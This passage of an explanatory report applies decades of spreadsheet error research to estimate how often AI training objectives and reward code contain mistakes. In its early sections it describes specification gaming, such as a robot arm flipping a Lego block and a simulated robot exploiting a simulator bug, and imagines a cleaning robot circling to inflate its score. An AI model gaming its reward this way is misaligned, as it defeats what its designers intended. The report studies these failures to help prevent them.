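# Error rates in spreadsheets and optimization models, and what they suggest about mistakes in AI training objectives

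## The question and the terms it needs

Spreadsheet error research is a small branch of the study of human error. Since the 1980s, researchers have had people build small models in laboratories, examined companies' working spreadsheets, and planted mistakes to see whether reviewers would find them. They have consistently found that careful professionals leave errors in most of the large spreadsheets they build. This bears on artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems against a score computed by code that people write. If large spreadsheets usually contain mistakes, what should one expect of the code that sets what an AI system aims at?

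### Models in a spreadsheet and models for a solver

A spreadsheet model calculates output values from input values. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, tested AI tools that build such models. One exercise was to calculate what someone spends on apples in thirty days. Each row of the sheet stands for a day. A person types in the inputs, which are the price of an apple in column B and the number bought in column C. Column D holds a formula, which on the first day multiplies B2 by C2. The builder writes the formula once and copies it down the column, and the program shifts the row numbers so that the next cell multiplies B3 by C3. A sum at the foot of the column would give the output, the month's spending.

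An auditor can count the thirty formulas in that column as thirty or as one. Counting unique formulas means counting the one the builder wrote and leaving out its copies. The choice matters because an error in the original is repeated in every copy. This happened in the tests. The tool was an add-on running on ChatGPT 4o, a model since superseded. When the exercise said "a month" instead of thirty days, the tool filled the cost column with plain numbers and put the formula one column too far to the right, where it multiplied apples bought by money spent in every row.

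An optimization model describes a decision in three parts, according to IEEE's reference page *Optimization models*: decision variables, which are the quantities someone can choose; an objective to make as large or as small as possible; and constraints that any acceptable choice must satisfy. A separate program, the solver, searches the permitted choices for the one with the best objective value. *How Do I Define a Model?*, a help page for a spreadsheet solver, uses the example of a factory that earns 75 on each plasma television, 50 on each LCD and 35 on each LED. The decision variables are how many of each to build, and the objective is total profit, calculated by multiplying each number by the profit per set and adding the results. The parts in stock would be a constraint. In a spreadsheet, this objective fits into one cell, so spreadsheets and optimization models overlap, and a mistake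 in that cell is both a spreadsheet error and an error in the objective the solver optimizes.

### What scores an AI system

Training an AI system follows the same plan with far more variables. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that training gradually adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to improve its value on an objective function, which expresses how well the model does at something a person has specified. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving a score, this function is usually called the reward function. It scores the system's behavior in training and so determines what training reinforces. For example, a cleaning robot's reward function might give it one point for each square meter of floor it covers.

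A grader is code, an answer key or another model used to decide whether an AI system's output is correct. Evaluation code is the program that gives the system its tasks, collects the outputs, passes each one to the grader and adds up the results.

The training pipeline is the chain of programs that selects data and tasks, runs the system on them, scores what it does and updates the parameters. It resembles a school where teachers set exercises, mark them, record the marks and use the record to plan next week's lessons. If a clerk enters the marks against the wrong pupils, those lessons will be badly planned even if the answer key was correct. When developers train a system on a grader's verdicts, the grader supplies the reward, so a wrong entry in its answer key becomes an error in the objective.

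### Two ways to get an objective wrong

Objective misspecification is a gap between what builders set a system to optimize and what they wanted. One source is implementation error, in which the code or formula does not compute what its author meant it to. Suppose the author of the cleaning robot's reward meant to give a point for each new square meter but forgot the line that marks a square as done. The robot can then collect points forever by driving back and forth over one patch of carpet. The other source is formulation error, in which the code computes the measure its author intended, but that measure does not capture the goal. If the code counts each square once, as planned, a robot with its brush raised still scores as well as one that scrubs, because the reward measures coverage rather than cleaning.

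Both kinds of error have occurred in practice. In January 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) traces the loss to one wrong date in the calculation of the fund's mandated benchmark, against which its investments are measured. This was an implementation error in a target. Rudner and Toner describe a formulation error in a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so it favored applicants who resembled them and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to discover this. The tool had learned what it was designed to learn, but Amazon wanted it to identify strong candidates.

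Rudner and Toner use different categories. They separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants, for instance a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything), the design specification (the objective the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). A slip in the code and a poor idea both make the design specification differ from the ideal one, so this scheme does not distinguish them. The distinction matters because different checks find them. A reviewer who compares the robot's code with a written statement of what it should compute can spot the missing line, but will miss a poor idea that appears in both, since the code and the statement agree.

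The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) note in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* that some errors arise while someone is formulating a model, before any spreadsheet exists. But an auditor who has only the finished file often cannot tell whether a wrong formula came from a misread problem, a gap in knowledge or a typing accident. The same is presumably true of reward code when its developers did not write down what they intended.

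Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a red Lego block's bottom face. The developers hoped the arm would stack the block on a blue one, but it flipped the block over instead.

The Lego reward contained a formulation error, since its designers meant to measure the height of that face. Other cases in the same collection involve faulty code. One simulated robot, for example, exploited a bug in the simulator to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. Krakovna and colleagues attribute even this case more to the designers' false assumptions about the simulator than to the bug itself. That is a fair point about blame, but it makes implementation errors harder to count. A misspecified objective may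 also have no visible effect on behavior until some system finds the loophole, which is a reason to ask what errors we should expect given the record in other models.

### Where the record comes from

Raymond Panko, professor emeritus at the University of Hawaii's Shidler College of Business, ran many of the laboratory experiments and compiled tables of other researchers' results. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, or EuSpRIG, gave researchers in the field a place to meet. *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (Chadwick, 2007) describes how researchers at the University of Greenwich and the University of Wales Institute Cardiff founded it in March 1999 with HM Customs & Excise, a British tax authority. The authority's auditors were worried about the spreadsheets businesses used for their value-added tax declarations. EuSpRIG also keeps a public archive of spreadsheet disasters,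 and Thorne and Collins sorted 121 of them, from 1995 to 2026, by type of failure. Because the archive depends on press reports, it holds mostly severe cases and can't be used to estimate how often spreadsheets go wrong.

Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson worked on the *Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project*, a three-year effort at Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, supported by a grant from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team surveyed spreadsheet designers and users and received nearly 1,600 responses. The school's list of results, *Products & Publications*, also includes an audit of 50 spreadsheets then in use at companies and a separate study of how much the errors mattered.

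Panko and the Tuck group differ over how much the evidence can establish. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Panko calls the research "substantial, compelling, and unanimous". Powell and colleagues agree that no examination of actual spreadsheets has shown errors to be rare. But they found that researchers defined errors in different ways, often did not report how they had looked for them, and rarely described the spreadsheets they had examined. They concluded that nobody could yet give managers a reliable figure. Both positions can be right, because studies can agree that errors are not rare without establishing how common they are. That uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to apply a spreadsheet error rate to another field.

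This report looks at spreadsheets partly because there are so many of them. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, estimated that tens of millions of managers and professionals create hundreds of millions of spreadsheets a year. Legal proceedings over the energy company Enron brought to light 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, which held more than 20 million formula cells in total. Many spreadsheets are also important. In one survey of 256 developers that Panko cites, 42 percent named their chief executive as the highest-level user of the data in a spreadsheet they had built.

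Spreadsheets are also convenient to study. The inputs, formulas and outputs are usually in one file, which an auditor can read in full. In a laboratory, a researcher can set a word problem with a known answer and count the errors in participants' spreadsheets.

Spreadsheets also usually go untested. According to Powell and colleagues, the arrival of the personal computer shifted control of software development from professionals to millions of spreadsheet users, few of whom had formal training. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, observes that these users rarely test a finished spreadsheet, and suggests that they are too sure of their own accuracy. Chadwick describes a City of London insurance company that had 18,000 spreadsheets on its office server in 1999. When managers asked staff to archive the ones they no longer used, they archived 700. Staff made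 new models by cutting and pasting parts of old ones, and nobody checked any of them at any stage. Such habits leave errors in place for researchers to find, and make spreadsheets an awkward stand-in for professionally tested code.

### From a spreadsheet to an objective

The argument from spreadsheets to AI objectives takes two steps, and either could fail. The first extends the findings about spreadsheets to other models that people build. Panko supports this step with a finding from the 1980s, when researchers in different fields discovered that people make errors at nearly the same rate on tasks of similar mental difficulty, including writing program code. On this account, the spreadsheet program isn't the cause of the errors; in Panko's words, "People are error prone." If that is right, someone writing a reward function should make mistakes about as often as someone writing a budget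 of similar complexity.

But software companies test much more heavily than spreadsheet builders do, and only the errors that survive testing reach an AI system. Powell and colleagues doubt even a smaller generalization, from laboratory spreadsheets, which one person builds quickly, to the large ones that teams build and reuse in companies. AI tools now write models too, as the apple exercise shows, and data on human error apply to those models only to the extent that people specify and check them.

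The second step goes from errors in general to errors in an objective. Many mistakes in a training pipeline's code will crash a program or waste computing time without changing the objective. A mistake that does change the objective has a different effect from an error in a report. Suppose someone at the television factory types 5 instead of 75 for the profit on a plasma set. A sheet that only reports profit will show a total that is too low, and a manager may well be unhappy with it. A solver using the same cell will plan few plasma sets or none wherever the three types compete for the same parts, because at that profit plasma sets are hardly worth making.

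Krakovna and colleagues expect this problem to grow as optimizers improve. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, where a poorer one would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designers wanted. Strong optimization may also make some errors easier to notice. Rudner and Toner think the simplest cases, such as a simulated robot exploiting a simulator bug, usually become obvious well before deployment. They worry more about subtle cases that pass every test and become apparent only over a long time or at large scale.

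## What counts as an error in a model

The measured error rate of spreadsheets depends partly on what counts as an error. Panko cites an experiment by Brown and Gould (1987) in which 63 percent of the spreadsheets had errors, counting omissions (things the model needed but did not contain). Excluding omissions, the figure was 44 percent.

### Panko and Halverson's categories

Panko and Richard Halverson published a classification in 1996 that many later studies used at least in part. They first separated quantitative errors from qualitative ones (Panko, 2008, *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*). A quantitative error makes a final value wrong. A qualitative error leaves the results correct for now but makes later mistakes more likely. The most common qualitative error is typing a number into a formula where a cell reference belongs.

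They then divided quantitative errors into three types. Mechanical errors are slips, such as mistyping a number or clicking on the wrong cell. Logic errors are incorrect formulas, which people write because they chose the wrong method or expressed the right one badly. Someone who misunderstands depreciation, for instance, will enter the wrong formula for it however carefully they type. Omissions are things left out of the model, such as the second worker in a labor estimate for a two-person job.

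Panko and Halverson also asked how easily one person can convince another that an error exists. Earlier researchers had used "Eureka errors" for mistakes that are obvious once someone points them out. When Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in teams, they noticed that teams often ignored a member's correct warning about certain errors. They called these Cassandra errors, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Working in groups is a good way to reduce Eureka errors, but it did very little to reduce Cassandra errors.

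In one test the categories worked almost perfectly, although the researchers applying them had set the exercise and knew the right answer. Panko and Halverson separately marked the spreadsheets from an experiment and found the same 209 quantitative errors. They disagreed about the type of only one mistake, made by three participants who added expenses to revenues to get income, instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and after a discussion they settled on mechanical.

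### How the mix changes with the task

In one of Panko and Halverson's experiments, 45 percent of the errors were logic errors, 31 percent were omissions and 23 percent were mechanical. Panko and Sprague (1998) gave people a different task and got 44 percent logic errors, 53 percent omissions and 3 percent mechanical errors. Panko thinks the share of omissions was so large because one sentence in the task overloaded people's memory. It said that crews of two would build two walls, spending three eight-hour days on each. Each wall therefore needs 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labor, and almost all the omissions came from leaving out one of those three numbers. A participant who forgot the crew size, for example, would have allowed only 24 hours.

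A third set of spreadsheets came from 82 people who each built a projected income statement. Of their errors, 41 percent were mechanical, 28 percent were logic errors and 21 percent were omissions (the published shares add up to only 90 percent). Panko later split the mechanical errors into slips of the hand, which made up 19 percent of all errors, and lapses of memory, which made up 22 percent. Many of the lapses happened while people were reading off two years of unit costs for labor and materials. Since the mechanical share ranges from 3 to 41 percent across these tasks, there is no typical mix of errors to apply to another field.

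The mix of errors also changes while someone is working. Allwood (1984), whose categories Panko and Halverson adapted, watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were execution errors, such as doing a sum incorrectly. The students noticed 83 percent of these, so execution errors made up only 29 percent of those left at the end. Skipped steps were only 9 percent of the errors made, but the students noticed none of them, so they also made up 29 percent of those left. A count taken from finished work will therefore understate the share of execution errors people make and overstate the share of skipped steps.

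### What an auditor can identify

Since a finished file rarely reveals the cause of an error, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, object to sorting errors by cause, as Panko and Halverson did. Even if the original builder got a formula right, a later user may have changed it. After considerable testing they settled on six types that they thought an auditor could recognize reliably:

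- Logic error: someone has used a formula incorrectly, and the result is wrong.
- Reference error: a formula refers to the wrong cell or cells.
- Hard-coding: a formula contains a typed number, and this is dangerous enough to matter.
- Copy/paste error: a formula is wrong because someone copied it inaccurately.
- Data input error: an input value is wrong.
- Omission error: a formula is wrong because a cell it uses is blank.

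"Omission" is much narrower here than in Panko and Halverson's scheme. An auditor can see a blank cell, but a cost that nobody thought to include usually leaves no trace in the file. Two studies could therefore report the share of errors that are omissions and be counting different things.

Powell and colleagues tried to get around the problem of causes by talking to the spreadsheets' developers. They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and raised 381 issues. After discussing each issue with the spreadsheet's developer, they classified 117 as errors and the rest as poor practices or not problems. In an earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, they could not consult the developers and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong.

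Asking developers is a sensible way to identify implementation errors, because they know what they meant a formula to do. It is less suitable for Cassandra errors, because a developer who doesn't accept a criticism will presumably insist that the formula is right. Powell and colleagues very rarely had to explain to a developer why something was an error. This may be because most spreadsheet errors are obvious, or because the method mainly finds obvious ones.

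### Three hard cases

Suppose a formula contains this year's tax rate as a typed number. The result is right today, so Panko and Halverson would call this a qualitative error. Powell and colleagues ignored most hard-coded numbers in their 25 spreadsheets because they were unlikely to be outright errors, but did raise those that contradicted each other. They also point out that few people would object to the 1 in "1 + growth rate". The tax rate is a problem because it will change. Teo and Tan (1997) found that students who typed numbers into formulas made more errors later, when they had to try out different assumptions.

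A formula can also refer to the wrong cell and still give the right answer, if both cells hold the same value. In the 25 spreadsheets, 47 of the 117 errors had no effect on the results, often for this reason. Panko and Halverson consider only values, so they would not count this as a quantitative error. Powell and colleagues counted it as a reference error. Their rule seems better for a model that people will keep using, since the formula gives the wrong answer as soon as the two cells differ.

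The hardest formulas to classify are those with flaws that the developer knows about and accepts. Some developers told the auditors they knew a formula "wasn't quite right" but had kept it because it gave the right answer. Others said that a result was close enough, or that nobody used it any more. A formula that the developer intended as an approximation is not an implementation error. It may still be a formulation error if it is too rough for the decision that depends on it, and the developer isn't necessarily the best judge of that.

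### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP and compared average economic growth across the groups. For twenty advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, they reported growth of roughly 3 to 4 percent a year in the three lower-debt groups and −0.1 percent in the group with debt above 90 percent of GDP. The US House of Representatives passed a budget plan that cited the paper as its only evidence on how high public debt affects growth.

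Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures for a course and could not do so from the data the economists had posted. In April 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet. Herndon and the two teachers of the course, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, then found several problems in it. They describe them in Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

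The best-known error is in the formula that averaged the countries, which covered rows 30 to 44 of the sheet instead of 30 to 49 and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission affected the high-debt group. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 percent of GDP in this period, and the economists had already excluded the years in which Australia and Canada did. Belgium had 25 years above that level, with average growth of 2.6 percent.

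The seven remaining countries were Greece, with average growth of 2.9 percent, Ireland and the United Kingdom with 2.4 each, Italy with 1.0, Japan with 0.7, the United States with −2.0 and New Zealand with −7.6. Their average is 0.0 percent, and including Belgium raises it to 0.3. The published figure was slightly below zero because someone had copied New Zealand's −7.6 into the summary sheet as −7.9.

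Both of these are implementation errors. The range error is also a Eureka error, because nobody who saw it could defend it. Its cause is less clear. Someone may have dragged the selection too short, or added five countries later and forgotten to extend the formula.

The other two criticisms concern method. Reinhart and Rogoff excluded the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when those countries had high debt and were mostly growing fast. They kept the same years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four. They also averaged the years within each country before averaging across countries, so each country counted equally. New Zealand had only one year left in the high-debt group, 1951, and that year counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. Herndon and colleagues restored the missing data and gave every year equal weight, which produced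 average growth of 2.2 percent.

From that starting point, the range error, the exclusions and the country weighting would each lower the figure to 1.9 percent on their own. The exclusions and the weighting together lower it to 0.3 percent, because they give one very bad year in New Zealand an eighth of the weight. Adding the range error lowers it by only another 0.3 points.

In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted the range error and its size, but not the criticisms of their method. They also checked every cell and found a few blank ones that had shifted some of their other figures by 0.1 to 0.2 points. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) defends equal weighting of countries as normal in international finance. He argues that it keeps one country's peculiarities from dominating the average. It also allows for growth in one year tending to resemble growth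 in the next, which means that 19 years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Rogoff denies omitting data selectively, saying that they dropped postwar observations only where they still had doubts about the data and that their longer series, going back to the 1800s, excluded nothing. He also complains that the critics picked one of four estimates, and not the one he and Reinhart preferred.

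Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, concedes that if the spreadsheet error had been the only problem, there would have been nothing of substance to discuss. But he finds it odd to defend the weighting as protection against one country's peculiarities, given how it treated New Zealand. This seems a strong point against the published average, though not against equal weighting in general. Reading the formulas will not show whether the weighting was a mistake, because the weighting formula did what its authors wanted. If it was a mistake, it was a formulation error of the Cassandra type.

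The two sides classified the missing New Zealand years differently. Herndon and colleagues list them among the deliberate exclusions. Reinhart and Rogoff restored two of them, 1948 and 1949, and called this a coding correction, because a table accompanying their spreadsheet had listed those years as part of the sample. With the two years included, average growth in the high-debt group was 1.0 percent using their original source for New Zealand's growth, and 2.0 percent using the country's own historical statistics. Rogoff says the original source probably contained a transcription error. The choice of source changed the result by about three times as much as the range error that made the spreadsheet famous, and an auditor who read only the formulas would have missed it.

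### The same errors in a reward function

Most of these categories have a counterpart in reward functions. The examples below use the cleaning robot that earns a point for each new square meter of floor.

| Spreadsheet error | In a reward function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Wrong sign or scale | The author adds points for hitting furniture instead of subtracting them, or types 10 instead of 1 |
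| Reference | Wrong variable | The code reads distance driven instead of area covered |
| Logic | Wrong formula | The code averages coverage across rooms, so a small bathroom counts as much as a large hall |
| Copy/paste | Settings from another system | The code still contains an older robot's brush width |
| Omission (Panko and Halverson) | Missing term | There is no penalty for knocking over a vase |
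| Omission (Powell and colleagues) | Term without an input | The noise penalty reads a microphone that nobody connected, so it is always zero |
| Data input | Wrong or stale data | The floor plan is older than the new kitchen |
| Hard-coding | Number that is right only for now | A bonus starts at 40 square meters, the size of the test apartment |

The wrong sign is the same mistake Panko and Halverson disagreed about, when three participants added expenses to revenues. The averaging across rooms is like the disputed weighting of countries, and it is an implementation error only if the author meant every square meter to count equally. A missing term can also be either kind of error. Leaving out a penalty for broken vases is an implementation error if the written design included it and the programmer forgot it, but a formulation error if nobody thought about vases, even though the code is the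 same in both cases.

Stale data is different because code that was once correct can become wrong without anyone changing it. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify it in spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues note that one elaborate classification treats using out-of-date data as a qualitative error, although it presumably makes the current results wrong.

Quantitative and qualitative errors are harder to tell apart in a reward function than in a spreadsheet. An auditor can check whether a spreadsheet's results are right for its current inputs, but a reward function has to score whatever the robot does, including things it hasn't tried yet. A reward might mistakenly measure the distance a cleaning robot drives instead of the area it cleans. As long as the robot never crosses its own path, it covers more floor the farther it drives, so the reward ranks its attempts correctly and the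 error has no effect, like the wrong references to cells that held the right value. But if the robot learns to drive in circles, it will get a high score for cleaning very little. An error that a spreadsheet auditor could reasonably treat as harmless may therefore be worth counting in a reward function.

### Errors that an audit cannot see

Before auditing finished spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues knew that they would not find errors in how someone had formulated the problem or used the model. They wrote that such errors "may be the most consequential", but this was a judgment, since they had no way to count them. They also could not check most of the data, because few spreadsheets documented where it came from.

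Panko came to a similar view from research on human error. Psychologists distinguish mistakes, where the plan is wrong, from slips and lapses, where someone carries out a good plan badly. Planning mistakes happen away from the spreadsheet and leave little trace in it. Panko therefore expects people who check only the spreadsheet to miss many errors, perhaps most, and recommends also examining the requirements, designs and algorithms.

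Interviews with managers offer weak support for this. Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers whose organizations rely on spreadsheets. According to Powell and colleagues, the managers most often mentioned inaccurate data, followed by errors inherited from reused spreadsheets and then errors in the model. Misuse of functions and copy/paste errors, which an auditor can find by reading formulas, came fourth and seventh. Memory is not a reliable way to count errors, but the managers' list does not look much like one an auditor would produce.

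Laboratory experiments capture more because the researcher knows the right answer, so an error is visible when participants misread the problem. Some of what Panko and Halverson counted as logic errors and omissions are therefore formulation errors, though their percentages don't separate these out. But these experiments don't test whether people choose the right goal, because the problem statement sets it for them. Participants in the wall experiment had to work out the hours of labor, and nobody asked them whether that was the right thing to estimate. People who design a reward function have to answer that sort of question before they write any code.

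The published counts therefore consist mostly of implementation errors. If they apply to reward functions at all, they can only suggest a minimum for objective misspecification overall. The same kind of count would include the line missing from the cleaning robot's code, but probably not the decision to reward coverage.

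## How often people make errors when they build models

Researchers often express human error as a base error rate, the long-run number of errors per 100 actions of a given kind. Panko puts the rate at about 0.5 for very simple actions, such as flipping a switch, and usually between 1 and 5 for actions that take some thought, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. People rarely notice such low error rates in everyday life, but these rates matter in a model because formulas feed other formulas, and one mistake can make the final figure wrong.

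### Errors per line and per cell

The largest counts come from companies that use code inspection, a formal review in which several people read a program line by line, first alone and then in a meeting. Panko collected four sets of results, covering around 10,000 inspections. In the largest, with more than 6,000 inspections, reviewers found errors in 1.9 percent of lines. The figure was 2.0 percent in the National Software Quality Experiment, 3.2 percent in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and 3.7 percent in 2.5 million lines over eight releases at AT&T. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, cite two studies in which difficult programs had at least twice the error rate of simple ones.

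Panko averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on various spreadsheet tasks, and found that they made errors in 3.9 percent of cells. This is close to the AT&T figure, but partly by chance, because writing a cell and writing a line of code take different amounts of work. Industrial inspectors also count only the errors they find, unlike laboratory researchers, so the true industrial rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

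Some published rates are much higher because they include errors that people later corrected. The highest, 21 percent, comes from an experiment that recorded keystrokes, and apparently means that 12 of 56 formulas took more keystrokes than the minimum. Powell and colleagues compare this to typing, where someone may hit the wrong key 5 to 10 percent of the time and still produce a document with far less than 1 percent of its characters wrong.

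Experience helps less than one might expect. Panko and Sprague gave their wall-building exercise to undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet practice, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Their cell error rates were 2.2, 2.1 and 1.1 percent, respectively. The experienced group's rate was about half that of the others, but the group had only 17 members and the difference was not statistically significant. Swain and Guttman (1983), whom Panko cites, also estimated that novices have at most twice the error rate of practiced workers. They expected stress to matter more, and multiplied even an experienced person's error rate by five for diagnosis and decision-making under moderately high stress.

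Low error rates per cell still produced many faulty spreadsheets. In the experiments that Panko had tabulated by 2000, 51 percent of 1,170 spreadsheets contained an error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. People who build spreadsheets don't expect this. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, the median participant estimated a 10 percent chance of having made an error, but 86 percent had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were among the 14 percent without errors, well over half raised their hands.

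### From one formula to a whole model

Suppose that each formula in a model has a probability p of being wrong, and that an error in one formula makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a given formula is right is then 1 − p. The probability that all n formulas are right is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

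If a builder makes errors in 1 percent of formulas, the chance that 100 formulas are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent. At the laboratory average error rate of 3.9 percent, the chance of at least one error is 98 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 formulas, far lower than the rate in any of these studies.

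The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of errors in copied formulas. If the thirty copied cost formulas in the apple exercise each had an independent 1 percent chance of error, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one was wrong. But if the program copies correctly, all thirty are right whenever the original is right, so the chance is 1 percent. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, therefore count a block of copied formulas once.

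In *Correctness is not enough* (2008), Pryor, a consultant who reviews spreadsheets, estimated the chance that each of six real spreadsheets contained an error, assuming an error rate of 1 percent per unique formula. The largest had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas, which gave a 94 percent chance of an error. For four of the others, the chance was between 81 and 97 percent. The sixth had 37 unique formulas, which gave a 31 percent chance, but this figure is misleadingly low because the spreadsheet did most of its calculations in separate program code. Pryor had difficulty checking these predictions because hardly any of the spreadsheets she reviews come with an adequate statement of what they are meant to calculate.

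Errors are not fully independent even when only unique formulas are counted. Bradley and McDaid note that formulas that use the same function or sit close together may be wrong together. Differences between builders have a similar effect. Suppose half of all builders never make errors and the other half make them in 2 percent of formulas. The average error rate is 1 percent, but only 43 percent of models with 100 formulas will contain an error, instead of the 63 percent expected if every builder had the average rate, because the errors are concentrated in half the models. A calculation that assumes independent errors therefore tends to overstate the share of models with errors, though it also leaves out omissions, which lowers its estimate.

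### The audits behind the 94 percent figure

Researchers use field audits to find out how often spreadsheets in actual use are wrong, which experiments cannot show. Nobody knows beforehand how many errors the audited spreadsheets contain. The most quoted result in spreadsheet error research, that 94 percent of spreadsheets contain errors, combines seven audits with results from 1995 to 2004.

According to Panko and Ordway, when two accounting firms checked spreadsheets, Coopers and Lybrand reported an error only if it changed a bottom-line value by at least 5 percent, and KPMG only if it would make a difference to decision makers. Using code inspection with teams of three, Hicks found 45 errors in one large capital budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX. Lukasik checked two spreadsheets by rebuilding them in a financial modeling language. Butler, at the British tax authority,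 examined seven spreadsheets that businesses had submitted with their taxes and reported only errors large enough to require more tax.

Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2008), in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, describe an audit at an international company based in Vienna. A computer science student spent ten weeks in the accounting department checking three workbooks, and counted something as an error only if the workbook's creator agreed. The company had been convinced he would find nothing. Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 project financing models that the consultancy Mercer Finance and Risk Consulting had audited.

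| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Error rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers and Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Not reported | |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | Not reported | |
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Cells |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% | Cells |
| Butler | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Formula cells |
| Clermont and colleagues | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Non-empty cells |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | Unique formulas |
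| Weighted average | 88 | 94% | 5.2% | Mixed |

The average of 94 percent depends on leaving out older audits. When Panko included them in 2000, only 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets had errors. Most of the 367 came from an earlier British tax audit, in which 11 percent of 273 spreadsheets had errors that required more tax. In another older audit, one person spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five. Panko excluded such studies because auditing methods had improved after 1995. That is reasonable, since a quick look misses many errors.

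But better methods may not explain the whole difference. Powell and colleagues say that Butler used the same procedure in 1992, when 11 percent of tax spreadsheets had errors, and in 2000, when 86 percent did. The tax authority's procedure allowed auditors to stop early if a spreadsheet seemed unlikely to contain significant errors, so the seven spreadsheets in the later study may have been ones that looked likely to contain them. Pryor notes that selection can also lower the measured error rate, if auditors receive the spreadsheets that matter most to a company and have already had the most scrutiny.

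### The criticism from Tuck

Powell and colleagues object to both averages. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little or no information about what they counted as an error or how they looked for them. The auditors also examined different kinds of spreadsheets and rarely described them, so managers could not tell whether the results applied to their own spreadsheets.

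Their most damaging criticism concerns the 5.2 percent error rate. Lawrence and Lee supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind it, but their 6.9 percent was the share of unique formulas that Mercer's auditors raised an "issue" about when they first saw a model, not the rate of errors in finished spreadsheets. Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue or say how many turned out to be errors. The models had 2,182 unique formulas on average, so the auditors raised roughly 150 issues per model. The builders then revised each model an average of six times before it was complete.

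In the Tuck group's audit of 25 spreadsheets, 31 percent of the issues raised turned out to be errors. As a rough correction, if the same share of Mercer's issues were errors, the 6.9 percent would fall to about 2.1 percent, which would still describe first drafts. Without Lawrence and Lee, the average for the other 13 spreadsheets is less than 1.5 percent. The 94 percent figure changes less, falling to 91 percent without the Mercer models, although the doubts about definitions and selection remain.

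The averages also combine rates that have different denominators. Clermont and colleagues published enough detail about the three workbooks in the Vienna audit to calculate error rates from 0.4 to 5.9 percent, depending on what is counted. They found 1,832 cells with errors, which is 3.0 percent of the non-empty cells but 5.0 percent of the number of formula cells. Those cells came from 109 separate errors among 1,859 distinct formulas, or 5.9 percent. Two thirds of the error cells held a typed number where there should have been a formula. Only 241 cells, or 0.4 percent of the non-empty cells, had errors that had already made a result wrong.

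Even the share of spreadsheets with errors depends on whether one counts workbooks or individual sheets. All three workbooks contained errors, so all three count as spreadsheets with errors in the 94 percent figure. Together they held 78 sheets, of which 62 percent contained errors.

Panko's 2016 review still gave the 94 percent figure, now for 85 spreadsheets, but left out the 5.2 percent average. It listed the Mercer audit without an error rate and gave rates only for Hicks and Lukasik. Those rates, from 1.2 to 2.5 percent, fit his general range of 1 to 5 percent but come from only three spreadsheets.

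### Fifty spreadsheets, one procedure

The Tuck group then ran an audit that avoided some of these problems. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) set out an eleven-step procedure and applied it to 50 spreadsheets from many different sources. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training in the procedure. They ran two commercial checking programs, examined the cells these flagged, and then read the remaining formulas. Each spreadsheet took a little over three hours on average. The sample was not random, and the auditors could not ask the developers what they had intended.

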